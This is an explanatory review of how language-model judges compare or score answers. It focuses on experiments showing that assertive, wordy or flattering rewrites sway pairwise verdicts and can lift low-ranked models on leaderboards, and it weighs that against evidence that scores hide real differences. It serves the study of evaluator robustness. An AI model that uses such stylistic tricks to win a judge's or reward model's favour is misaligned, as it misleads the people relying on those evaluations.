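# Pairwise and Pointwise Judging by Language Models: Which Is More Easily Swayed by Irrelevant Features?

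## The two ways of judging and the dispute between them

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. It is given a question, one or more answers and a description of what counts as good. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or sometimes can call a tie. In pointwise scoring, it scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. Both formats are much older than language models. Louis Thurstone described comparative judgement in 1927, and Rensis Likert described the rating scale in 1932.

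The two formats can give different verdicts on the same answers, and researchers disagree about which to trust. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that irrelevant features such as a confident tone reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences derived from pointwise scores. They conclude that scoring is safer for checking instruction-following or correctness. Other researchers think pairwise judging picks up real differences that scoring misses.

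### Why models do the judging

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer that a program could check. Human raters can judge the replies, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested strong models as a substitute and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, became a standard benchmark that uses a model judge. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, cite MT-Bench as their example of pointwise scoring and AlpacaEval, another widely used benchmark, as their example of pairwise judging.

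Judges also produce training labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model rates highly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model make the comparisons instead, which they estimate costs less than a tenth as much. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on these labels to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the labels came from people, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second version, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and that score served directly as the reward. Training can therefore use either pairwise or pointwise judgments, and the trained model can pick up the judge's faults. The survey *Reinforcement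 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists bias and overconfidence in the AI judge among the factors that can distort the training objective.

Some tasks require scoring. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, describe AI agents in which a judge checks each step as the agent takes it. The judge usually has one step to check and nothing to compare it with, so it has to score. Scoring also takes fewer judgments, since ranking ten answers takes ten scores, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 comparisons. Scores always give a single order, but pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 7.6% of samples with a large Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with a small one.

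### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can learn more from them than from the single number or letter the judge writes.

Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 7 puts a probability of 0.2 on "5", 0.5 on "6" and 0.3 on "7". Its most likely written verdict is 6. The weighted score multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results:

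0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.1 = 6.1

Lee and colleagues use this calculation for their 1-to-10 rewards, and Tripathi and colleagues follow them on a scale of 1 to 7. It improves score resolution, which is how small a difference between two answers the scale can register as the judge uses it. If the judge puts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same three numbers for a second answer, that answer's weighted score is 5.9. In whole numbers both answers get a 6, but the weighted scores put the first one ahead by 0.2. This only helps if the judge spreads its probability across several numbers. If it puts 0.99 on "6" for both answers, the weighted scores will be nearly identical too. To turn scores into a preference, researchers score both answers separately and choose the one with the higher score, counting equal scores as a tie.

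When comparing two answers, the judge responds with a label, such as "A" for the first answer shown and "B" for the second. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, calculate the probability that an answer is better by dividing the probability of its label by the sum of the two labels' probabilities.

Comparing answers in pairs introduces a problem that scoring one answer at a time does not have. Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, which is known as position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then asked judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, and in 75% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Those models are old, but the bias has persisted. In *Ask Which, Not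 How Good*, Anand (2026) found that a system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combine the results. Here is an invented example with two answers, X and Y, and a third label, "C", for a tie.

| Order | Probability of "A" (first answer) | Probability of "B" (second answer) | Probability of "C" (tie) |
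| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X first, Y second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y first, X second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

With the tie set aside, X's share is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 when X comes first. When Y comes first, Y's share is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for X. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two figures for X, which gives ½ × (0.75 + 0.45) = 0.60, so X wins. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any inconsistency counts as a tie. By that rule X and Y tie, because each won when it came first.

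So the same probabilities can yield a winner or a tie, depending on how ties are counted. Tripathi and colleagues also run both orders and aggregate the results, but they count a tie only when the judge's output is "C". Under their rule, a judge that picks a different answer when the order changes does not necessarily produce a tie. This matters because much of the dispute is about how readily a judge should call two answers equal.

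### Distracted evaluation

Swapping the order addresses bias that comes from the presentation, but not a judge's preference for something irrelevant in the answer itself, which Tripathi and colleagues set out to measure. They instruct the judge to assess one quality, which they call the primary criterion, such as whether an answer obeys a set of formatting rules like using exactly three paragraphs. A distractor feature is a property of the answer that is irrelevant to this criterion but may appeal to the judge. They test three: assertiveness, prolixity (dense and wordy language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

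Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, p for the primary criterion and p(y) for the quality of the answer on that criterion. Let y_f be the same answer after someone has added the distractor feature f, and let R(y | x, p) be the judge's evaluation of y. Distracted evaluation occurs when

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f).

The verdict changed even though the quality stayed the same. Under pointwise scoring, this means the two versions get different scores. Pairwise judging evaluates an answer only relative to another. The judge can compare y with y_f directly, where anything but a tie is a distracted verdict, or compare each of them with the same rival answer.

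The condition p(y) = p(y_f) can be hard to guarantee. If the rewrite also made the answer clearer or more accurate, a judge asked about overall quality would be right to change its verdict. A program can confirm that both versions comply with formatting rules, but for open-ended answers the experimenter relies on the rewriting model to change only the style.

An example from MT-Bench shows what such a rewrite looks like. Some people board a bus at the terminal. At the first stop, half of them get off and four more get on. At the second, six get off and eight get on, leaving 25 on board. The problem is to find how many people boarded at the terminal. If n is that number, then n/2 + 4 − 6 + 8 = 25, so n = 38. The dataset's answer is 15, which cannot be right because 15 is odd and exactly half the passengers got off at the first stop. The follow-up question is how much the bus earned at $2 a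 ticket. The dataset's answer is $40, but 50 people boarded in all, so the correct answer is $100.

The assertive rewrite keeps all of these errors. It reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal" and gives the takings as "unequivocally" $40. The prolix version gives the same figure of 15 after a "meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the sycophantic version opens with thanks to the user for an interesting problem before giving it too.

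Suppose a judge ranks the plain answer below a rival, then ranks the assertive version above that same rival. This is a preference flip, in which the answer first judged worse wins once it contains a distractor feature. The flip is hard to defend here because an assertive tone doesn't correct a wrong number, and it arguably makes the answer worse by giving readers less reason to check it.

### Isolation or comparison?

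Those who favour pointwise scoring think that scoring each answer separately keeps the judge focused on the criterion. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, illustrate this with an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a job as a research engineer. Bob may have stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and her fluency stands out when the two are compared side by side. An interviewer who assessed each candidate separately against the job requirements would be less likely to be swayed by it. On this account, a pairwise judge is most exposed when two answers meet the criterion equally well, because only tone and style are left to choose on.

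Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes a pattern that fits this account. Two OpenAI models kept picking winners between answers even though the average scores they gave those answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan interprets this to mean that a forced choice can turn a weak or nonexistent difference into a verdict.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise judging is sometimes better. They write that an interviewer gains useful context from seeing both candidates when the two are equally fluent, and in their tests pairwise judging did better than pointwise judging on ordinary MT-Bench answers.

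The case for pairwise judging starts from the observation that comparing is the easier task. Liusie and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score each one, and they expected the same of language models. To give a 6, a judge needs some idea of what a 6 is, and it has to hold on to that idea from one answer to the next and from easy prompts to hard ones. To say that X is better than Y it needs no such standard. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the topic and the difficulty cancel out. Zangooei and colleagues make a similar point about training data: two answers to one query that differ only in whether they meet the criterion reveal which feature decides the label, and scattered single examples do not. (They use the pairs for training only. Their finished judge works pointwise.)

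Researchers began to question scores soon after models were first used as judges. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that grading single answers "may be unable to discern subtle differences" between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. Direct comparison produced ties in 3.9% and recovered much of the information lost in scoring.

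Yagubyan and Landesberg both found that judges barely separate two answers when scoring them but do separate them when comparing them, yet they drew opposite conclusions. Their set-ups partly explain why. Landesberg had reference labels for which answer was better, so a comparison could be shown to be right. Yagubyan had no such labels and deliberately chose pairs of strong answers. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room on the scale to show that one is better.

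The underlying disagreement is about how to interpret a score that does not change. If an answer is made more assertive and its score stays the same, the judge may be robust, having ignored the tone and attended to the criterion. Or the score may be too coarse to register the change, in which case it might also miss a change that matters. The definition of distracted evaluation cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends only on whether the verdict changes when quality is constant. Under this definition, a useless judge that gave every answer a 6 would never be distracted.

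The same bias can look different under the two formats. Suppose a judge's underlying estimate is 5.8 for one answer and 6.0 for a rival, and rewriting the first answer in a confident tone raises its estimate to 6.1. If the judge scores each answer separately in whole numbers, both get a 6 before and after the rewrite, and no preference flips. If it compares them directly and its choice follows the same estimates, it prefers the rival before the rewrite and the first answer after it, even though the tone had the same effect on its estimate in both formats. But a judge looking at one answer might instead work through the formatting rules and keep its estimate at 5.8 despite the tone. That would be real robustness, but a count of flipped preferences would not distinguish it from a bias hidden by rounding.

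*RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, treats pairwise judging as a test of whether a judge can tell two candidates apart, and pointwise scoring as a test of whether it can place one candidate on an absolute scale. A judge might be good at one of these and poor at the other. To find out which kind of stability a score has, one has to lower the quality of an answer by a known amount, for instance by breaking one of three formatting rules, and see whether the score falls.

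## The case for pointwise scoring: the experiment of Tripathi et al.

Tripathi and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with answers that break one, two or three formatting rules. They also ran two simpler tests. The flip test counts preference flips, and the equal-quality test pairs answers that follow the same rules equally well, so the right verdict is a tie.

### Prompts, rewrites and judges

The tests with formatting rules use IFEval-TweakSet, a set of 400 prompts that Tripathi and colleagues adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt combines a question with three rules. One prompt asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and requires the answer to use bullet points, include more than five capitalised words and avoid saying "yes" or "no". GPT-4 wrote the answers. The researchers chose kinds of rule that it could follow reliably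 and checked compliance by string matching.

The flip test uses MT-Bench answers from six early models, including GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B. The paper reports 1,689 first-turn responses in the human-rated part of the dataset. Six models answering 80 questions give only 480 responses, so 1,689 is presumably the number of judged pairs.

A language model also did the rewriting, GPT-4 for IFEval-TweakSet and OpenAI's o3-mini for MT-Bench. The assertive prompt specifies an authoritative, decisive and persuasive answer. The prolix one specifies dense sentences and technical vocabulary, as if one expert were addressing another. The sycophantic one specifies exceptional politeness and an encouraging tone. All three prohibit altering facts, correcting errors or changing numbers.

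Four open models served as judges: Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 3B and 72B from Alibaba. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. For IFEval-TweakSet, the judge's instructions are to check each formatting rule in turn, ignore length and be as objective as possible.

### The flip test

The procedure has four steps:

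1. The judge evaluates two original answers to an MT-Bench question. Its choice is the baseline.
2. The rewriting model adds one distractor feature to the losing answer and leaves the winner alone.
3. The same judge evaluates the new pair in the same format.
4. If the rewritten answer now wins, the preference has flipped.

The test doesn't use the human ratings. It measures only how often the judge departs from the baseline verdict, which may itself be wrong. Each cell below gives the percentage of preferences that flipped, first under pointwise scoring and then under pairwise judging.

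| Judge | Assertiveness | Prolixity | Sycophancy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 | 9.3 / 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 | 8.8 / 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 | 10.2 / 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 | 8.9 / 32.3 |

Pairwise preferences flipped nearly four times as often as pointwise ones, and the gap is wide in every cell of the table. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. The large Llama model flipped more often than the small one in pairwise judging. The large Qwen model flipped less often than the small one, but almost all of the drop came from assertiveness, where the rate fell from 41% to 25.5%. The published table has no margins of error, so differences of a few points between judges may mean little, but the difference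 between the formats is too large and too consistent to be a sampling accident.

### Answers of equal quality

On IFEval-TweakSet, the judges evaluated a plain answer that followed all three rules and a version that had a distractor feature and was supposed to follow them too. The small Llama judge gave the two answers identical pointwise scores in 84.6% of cases and the large one in 93.2%, with the two Qwen judges in between. In pairwise judging, the same four models called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

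In pairwise comparisons, the judges chose the rewritten answers more often than the originals. Reluctance to call a tie would not explain this, because a judge that guessed would pick the rewritten version about half the time. Assertiveness swayed the large judges most, while the small ones often favoured prolixity. Sycophancy worked better on the large Llama model than on the small one.

The pointwise result is less convincing, because a scale with poor score resolution would also produce many ties. One of the paper's examples also has a flaw. The prompt forbids the word "no", but the assertive version of the Arctic answer includes the phrases "this is no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". The plain version obeys the rule. A pairwise judge that prefers the assertive version makes a worse mistake than the paper describes. But a pointwise judge that gives both versions the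 same score has missed a violation, and the experiment would count that tie as the correct verdict. One example doesn't show how common such violations are.

### Confident answers that break the rules

For the graded test, GPT-4 wrote four answers to each prompt. One followed all three formatting rules, and the others broke one, two and three of them respectively. The researchers had assertive versions made of only the three worse answers. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the judge ranks the fully compliant answer above the faulty one. The researchers report results on this test for the two large judges.

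Without the assertive tone, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, and did so more reliably when the worse answer broke more rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the worse answer broke one or two rules, but left pointwise accuracy about the same.

This test is the paper's best evidence for pointwise scoring. The flip test has no correct answer to compare a verdict with, and the useless judge that gives every answer a 6 would pass the equal-quality test. That judge would fail this test, because scores had to fall when an answer broke a rule and stay low when its tone became more confident. The pointwise scores did both. The pairwise verdicts can't be defended as a reasonable preference for confident prose, since the prompt asked only about formatting.

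Confident answers that broke all three rules did worse than those that broke only one, so the pairwise judges did not ignore the rules altogether. They seem to have given some weight to compliance and some to tone, which let tone make up for one or two violations more easily than for three.

The test is narrower than the flip test, though. It covers one distractor and two judges, and breaking one rule out of three is a fairly large fault. In at least one case, the rewrites also changed more than the tone. A prompt for a camera advertisement requires the keyword "innovative", which appears in the plain answer at the two-violation level but not in the assertive answer at the same level. The plain and assertive versions are therefore not perfectly matched, although a pairwise judge that prefers the assertive answer is still wrong, because the competing answer follows every rule.

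### Why comparison might be more exposed

Tripathi and colleagues also think that comparing answers amplifies unimportant differences such as tone. They suggest that small models may use wordiness or confidence as a stand-in for quality, and that larger ones may be more sensitive to social cues such as flattery. None of their three tests isolates these mechanisms.

A side experiment in the same paper does show that a judge's ranking of two answers depends on which other answer is ranked with them. Two Llama 3 judges ranked three answers at a time. The researchers then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the remaining two reversed. The order reversed in 7.1% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on whether the replaced answer came first or last.

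More direct evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, who used LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. They had pairwise judges write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. In those cases, the judge seems to have identified the fault but given it too little weight.

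Tripathi et al. then tried a hybrid in which the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then makes a pairwise choice using both analyses. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, the same as under pointwise scoring. When the judge wrote the two analyses in the same format but with both answers in view, accuracy was only 68.7%. For that judge, at least, the benefit came from analysing each answer alone. The hybrid did little for GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.2%.

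Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for judging instruction-following and correctness, and advise against binary preferences when the answers differ little in quality. They give the same warning about leaderboards, where they found that assertive rewriting could move low-ranked models up. They acknowledge that scores also have faults, including poor calibration and a lack of comparative context. They name no task for which pairwise judging is preferable, but their advice implies that it is acceptable when one answer is clearly better, which is also when the choice of format matters least.

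### Gaps in the design

The experiment's most important omission is a neutral rewrite, in which o3-mini would reword the answer but keep its tone. The flip test compares an original answer with a version by o3-mini, a much stronger writer than LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B, so the new version may be clearer or more fluent as well as more assertive. The results give some reason to suspect this, because three distractors with little in common had nearly the same effect. Averaged over the four judges, confidence flipped 35.5% of pairwise preferences, dense vocabulary 35.2% and politeness 34.9%. Much of the effect may come from o3-mini's prose, which all three kinds of rewrite share. If a neutral rewrite flipped 20% of preferences, the distractors would account for only 15 of the 35 percentage points.

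Some flips would also occur without any improvement. Yagubyan had two judges compare the same pairs 50 times each, in random order, and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one question reached 56%. The 13.6% can't simply be subtracted from 35%, because Tripathi and colleagues read the verdict from token probabilities and combine both orders, which removes much of the randomness. But when Yagubyan rephrased the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. A judge that almost never calls a tie will decide many pairs by a narrow margin, and a change in wording alone could reverse those verdicts.

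Ties complicate the pointwise figure as well. If two answers start with equal scores, there is no losing answer to rewrite and no preference to flip. Tripathi and colleagues do not give tie rates for MT-Bench or say how they counted tied pairs. If the total includes ties, the 9% understates how often pointwise preferences flipped. If half the pairs started tied, for example, 9% of all pairs would be 18% of the pairs that had a winner.

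Tripathi et al. also describe no human check that the MT-Bench rewrites kept quality equal. The prompts make this a concern. The assertive prompt asks for an answer that demonstrates "deep expertise" but forbids any change to the content, and a rewriting model may not manage both. The sycophantic prompt asks for courtesy and openness to other perspectives, which many readers would consider merits in an open-ended conversation. Formatting is an easier case because politeness doesn't affect the number of paragraphs.

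The judges may have had less chance to reason than the prompt suggests. They were instructed to go through the rules one by one, but the paper lists explanations and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict as future work. It is unclear whether reasoning would have helped pairwise judging. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, it lowered GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 85.9% to 83.1%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 63%. But *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias, reports that step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy on LLMBar for its Claude, GPT-4o and Llama judges.

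Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT judges because GPT models had written or rewritten much of the material, showed strong position bias and did not give access to the token probabilities. Jeong and colleagues partly fill this gap. On the adversarial pairs, pointwise scoring beat pairwise judging by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo (52.4% against 36.1%), by 10 with GPT-4o-mini, by 5 with GPT-4 and by less than 2 with GPT-4o (87.8% against 85.9%). So the advantage of pointwise scoring may shrink as judges improve, even though size alone made no consistent difference among the Llama and Qwen models.

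### Tests with newer judges

All four judges in the flip test date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of it on text with 2025 or 2026 models. Related studies suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured sensitivity to 12 kinds of bias and found average rates of 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For length alone, the rates were 66 and 11.2. The direction of the bias can also differ between judges. When *Judging the Judges* tested answers padded with filler, Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one.

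*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a large study, appears to contradict the prolixity result. It tested 21 judges, including several from 2026, on pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.0011, yet prolix rewriting flipped 39% of that model's preferences in the experiment of Tripathi and colleagues. The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used unaltered answers, in which length is mixed up with quality. A prolix rewrite also changes the vocabulary and the writer's apparent expertise, which could sway a judge that is unaffected by length.

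*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart, in speech. It tested six models that judge the naturalness or overall quality of audio clips, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The edits were more tightly controlled than a rewrite by a language model. One test changed only the volume, raising it by 6 decibels. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. The pointwise scores barely changed. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the clips identical scores but still preferred the louder one in comparisons, and neither Gemini model's scores changed significantly.

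Huo and colleagues also had people listen to some of the pairs, which helps to distinguish biases specific to the judges from ordinary human preferences. Like the judges, listeners preferred the louder clips, at a rate of 0.612. Given two sentences with the same meaning, the pairwise judges preferred the more elaborate one at a rate of 0.707, compared with 0.547 for listeners, which was not clearly different from chance. Duration did not explain the judges' preference. When the researchers lengthened the concise clip by adding silence or repeating the speech, the judges preferred the original. Pointwise scores showed no consistent advantage for richer wording.

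However, four of the five judges that gave pointwise scores rated the same sentences differently depending on whether the speaker sounded neutral, happy, sad or angry. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores to happy and angry speech than to neutral speech. Where the scores did not change, Huo and colleagues interpret the stability less favourably than Tripathi and colleagues do. They argue that pointwise scoring often obscures a bias that comparison reveals.

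## The case for pairwise judging: do stable scores hide real differences?

A scale can look robust only because it is coarse. Suppose a judge's underlying estimates of two answers are 6.1 and 6.3, and rewriting the first answer in a more confident tone raises its estimate by 0.3. The table compares whole-number scores with a direct comparison based on the same estimates. In the last row, a real improvement of the same size replaces the change in tone.

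| Change to the first answer | Estimates | Whole-number scores | Direct comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.1 and 6.3 | 6 and 6, a tie | Second answer wins |
| Confident rewrite | 6.4 and 6.3 | 6 and 6, a tie | First answer wins |
| Real improvement | 6.4 and 6.3 | 6 and 6, a tie | First answer wins |

The whole-number scores hide the bias, but they miss the real improvement too.

Rounding can hide much larger effects than this. If the losing answer starts with a lower whole-number score than the winner, raising its estimate by a point or less can at most produce a tie. A judge could therefore have a bias of 0.9 points on a seven-point scale and never reverse the order of two answers with different scores, while direct comparison would flip every pair whose estimates started less than 0.9 apart.

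Probability-weighted scores don't have this problem, because they would register the move from 6.1 to 6.4 and flip just as the comparison does. Tripathi and colleagues compute weighted scores, which suggests that their 9% flip rate reflects real robustness. But they also report identical scores for most of their equal-quality pairs. Two different texts almost never produce the same seven probabilities, so the researchers must have rounded the scores or counted very close ones as equal. The paper defines a score as a whole number from 1 to 7, then describes a weighted score, but gives no rule for turning one into the other. The code released with the paper may contain that rule.

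If the researchers also rounded scores to whole numbers in the flip test, the 9% must consist of rewrites that raised a score by more than a point or turned a tie into a win. The test would have missed smaller biases, so the headline result would mean less. If they rounded only when counting ties, the objection largely fails for the flip test, and the gap between 9% and 35% needs another explanation.

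### Preferences that scores miss

Landesberg tested whether the preferences that scoring misses are correct. Llama models answered prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Each Llama answer had a reference quality label between 0 and 1. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, then compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores.

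The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average)

Recovery is the share of the gap in mean answer quality between random and perfect choice that the judge's choices close. If random choice gave a mean quality of 0.70, perfect choice 0.80 and the judge's choices 0.75, recovery would be 50%. On 7,000 pairs, switching from scores to comparisons removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

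GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When asked to compare these answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close labels to 94.1% for pairs with labels far apart. If its choices had not reflected real differences, about half of them would have been right.

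Some of the agreement could still come from style. Landesberg took the labels from an existing dataset and describes them as proxies for true quality. If the labels are biased towards the same polished style as GPT-5's verdicts, a stylistic preference would count as correct. The 7,000 pairs also include 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which inflates the recovery figures. GPT-5 also wrote its scores as plain numbers, so weighted scores might not have tied as often.

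In a smaller test, Landesberg made the scores finer by averaging five scores from the judge for each answer. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This small gain suggests that comparison does more than provide a finer scale.

The advantage did not hold in a stricter test, where the judge either scored four answers per prompt or compared all six possible pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 26.2% from scores and 12.3% from comparisons, over 100 prompts. With GPT-5, it was 79.8% from scores and 68.6% from comparisons, over 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

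These results are hard to generalise. GPT-5's scores recovered only 21% when it chose among four answers on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so the 40-prompt test must differ in some important way. In another analysis in the same paper, comparisons recovered 51.3% and scores 20.7% over 3,741 prompts, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The strong result for pairwise judging therefore applies to choosing between two answers, while the evidence on choosing among four is conflicting.

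Huo and colleagues found a similar hidden preference in speech. They added silence to the beginning and end of 80 clips without changing the speech itself. UniSRM, a judge that scores clips from 1 to 5, gave the original and padded versions identical scores in 84% of cases with half a second of silence at each end, and in 86% with a full second. In pairwise comparisons, however, it favored the original clips. Its preference for the padded clip was 0.250 with the shorter silence and 0.069 with the longer one, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

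Results from another model in the study suggest that the five-point scale was part of the reason. SpeechJudge-BTRM has the same base model as UniSRM but scores clips on a continuous scale. It gave padded clips lower scores, and the penalty grew with the length of the silence. The two models were trained differently, so the scale may not be the only cause. The other judges also behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored padded clips higher than the originals but had almost no preference between them in pairs, so its scores were more easily swayed than its pairwise verdicts. Whether the silence should count against a clip at all is debatable. If it shouldn't, UniSRM's pairwise verdicts showed a bias, and its scores would have been the safer basis for choosing a clip.

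A test in which one answer in each pair is known to be faulty avoids that ambiguity. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, paired answers that used a person's earlier conversations correctly with answers that misused them. Scores favoured the correct answer in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and favoured the wrong one in only about 1%, while direct comparison was right in 89.0%. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of scoring to about 81%, so most of the gap between the two methods came from ties. The researchers caution that seeing the answers side by side makes the task easier, and that a judge that does well on pairs may still fail to assess one answer alone.

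### Do comparisons invent differences?

Pointwise scores can reflect real faults. In the graded test by Tripathi and colleagues, the judges usually scored an answer lower when it broke a formatting rule, whatever its tone. Scores may still miss smaller differences. A pairwise comparison might reveal them, but the judge might also prefer one answer when there is no real difference.

Yagubyan argues that pairwise comparisons often show differences between answers that don't exist. The evidence is that when comparisons were repeated, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The study is small, with 29 tasks and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The judges also scored each answer 50 times.

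The trials measured how much verdicts varied when the same judgment was repeated, with no distractor added, and much of the instability came from random token sampling. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the judge choose its most likely token each time, cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The judges named winners despite average score gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, but the scores were noisy. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. Averaging 50 scores removes most of that noise, and two equally good answers would then differ by only about 0.1 points on average. Both observed gaps are larger, so the judges probably rated one answer consistently higher on at least some tasks, which a single round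 of scoring could easily have missed.

Yagubyan's significance test would not detect such a pattern. It was a test of whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 tasks, so the differences would cancel out if each model wrote the better answer on some tasks.

Repeated comparisons can also reveal a near-tie. If one answer wins only 28 times out of 50, the judge has little basis for choosing between the two. A single comparison cannot show this because it produces only a winner. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on one comparison, but weaker evidence that the differences between answers are not real.

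Huang and Zhou (2026) pose a stronger challenge to pairwise judging in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In one condition, it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and each paper received an Elo rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human reviewers' scores of 0.422 for direct scoring and 0.410 for Elo.

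Direct scoring and Elo made very different accept and reject decisions. Direct scoring gave 97% of papers a score between 6 and 8, and the cut-off for acceptance was 6, so it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the cut-off. Elo rejected 66.4% of them. Huang and Zhou suspected that the difference came from where the scores fell on the scale, since they had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10.

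To check, they used all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off until it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the human scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For direct scoring, kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of Elo at 0.079. Comparison had seemed better because of where the scores fell relative to the original cut-offs, not because it ordered the papers better. Direct scoring also needed three calls to the model per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

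The result does not rule out an advantage for pairwise judging when both answers respond to the same question. Conference papers address different topics, so comparing them loses the benefit of a shared prompt. Agreement was also poor under both methods. Moving a cut-off cannot separate papers with the same score. In the smaller sample, 87 of the 232 papers tied for the highest direct score, so it is impossible to pick the best 20 from those scores alone.

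### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

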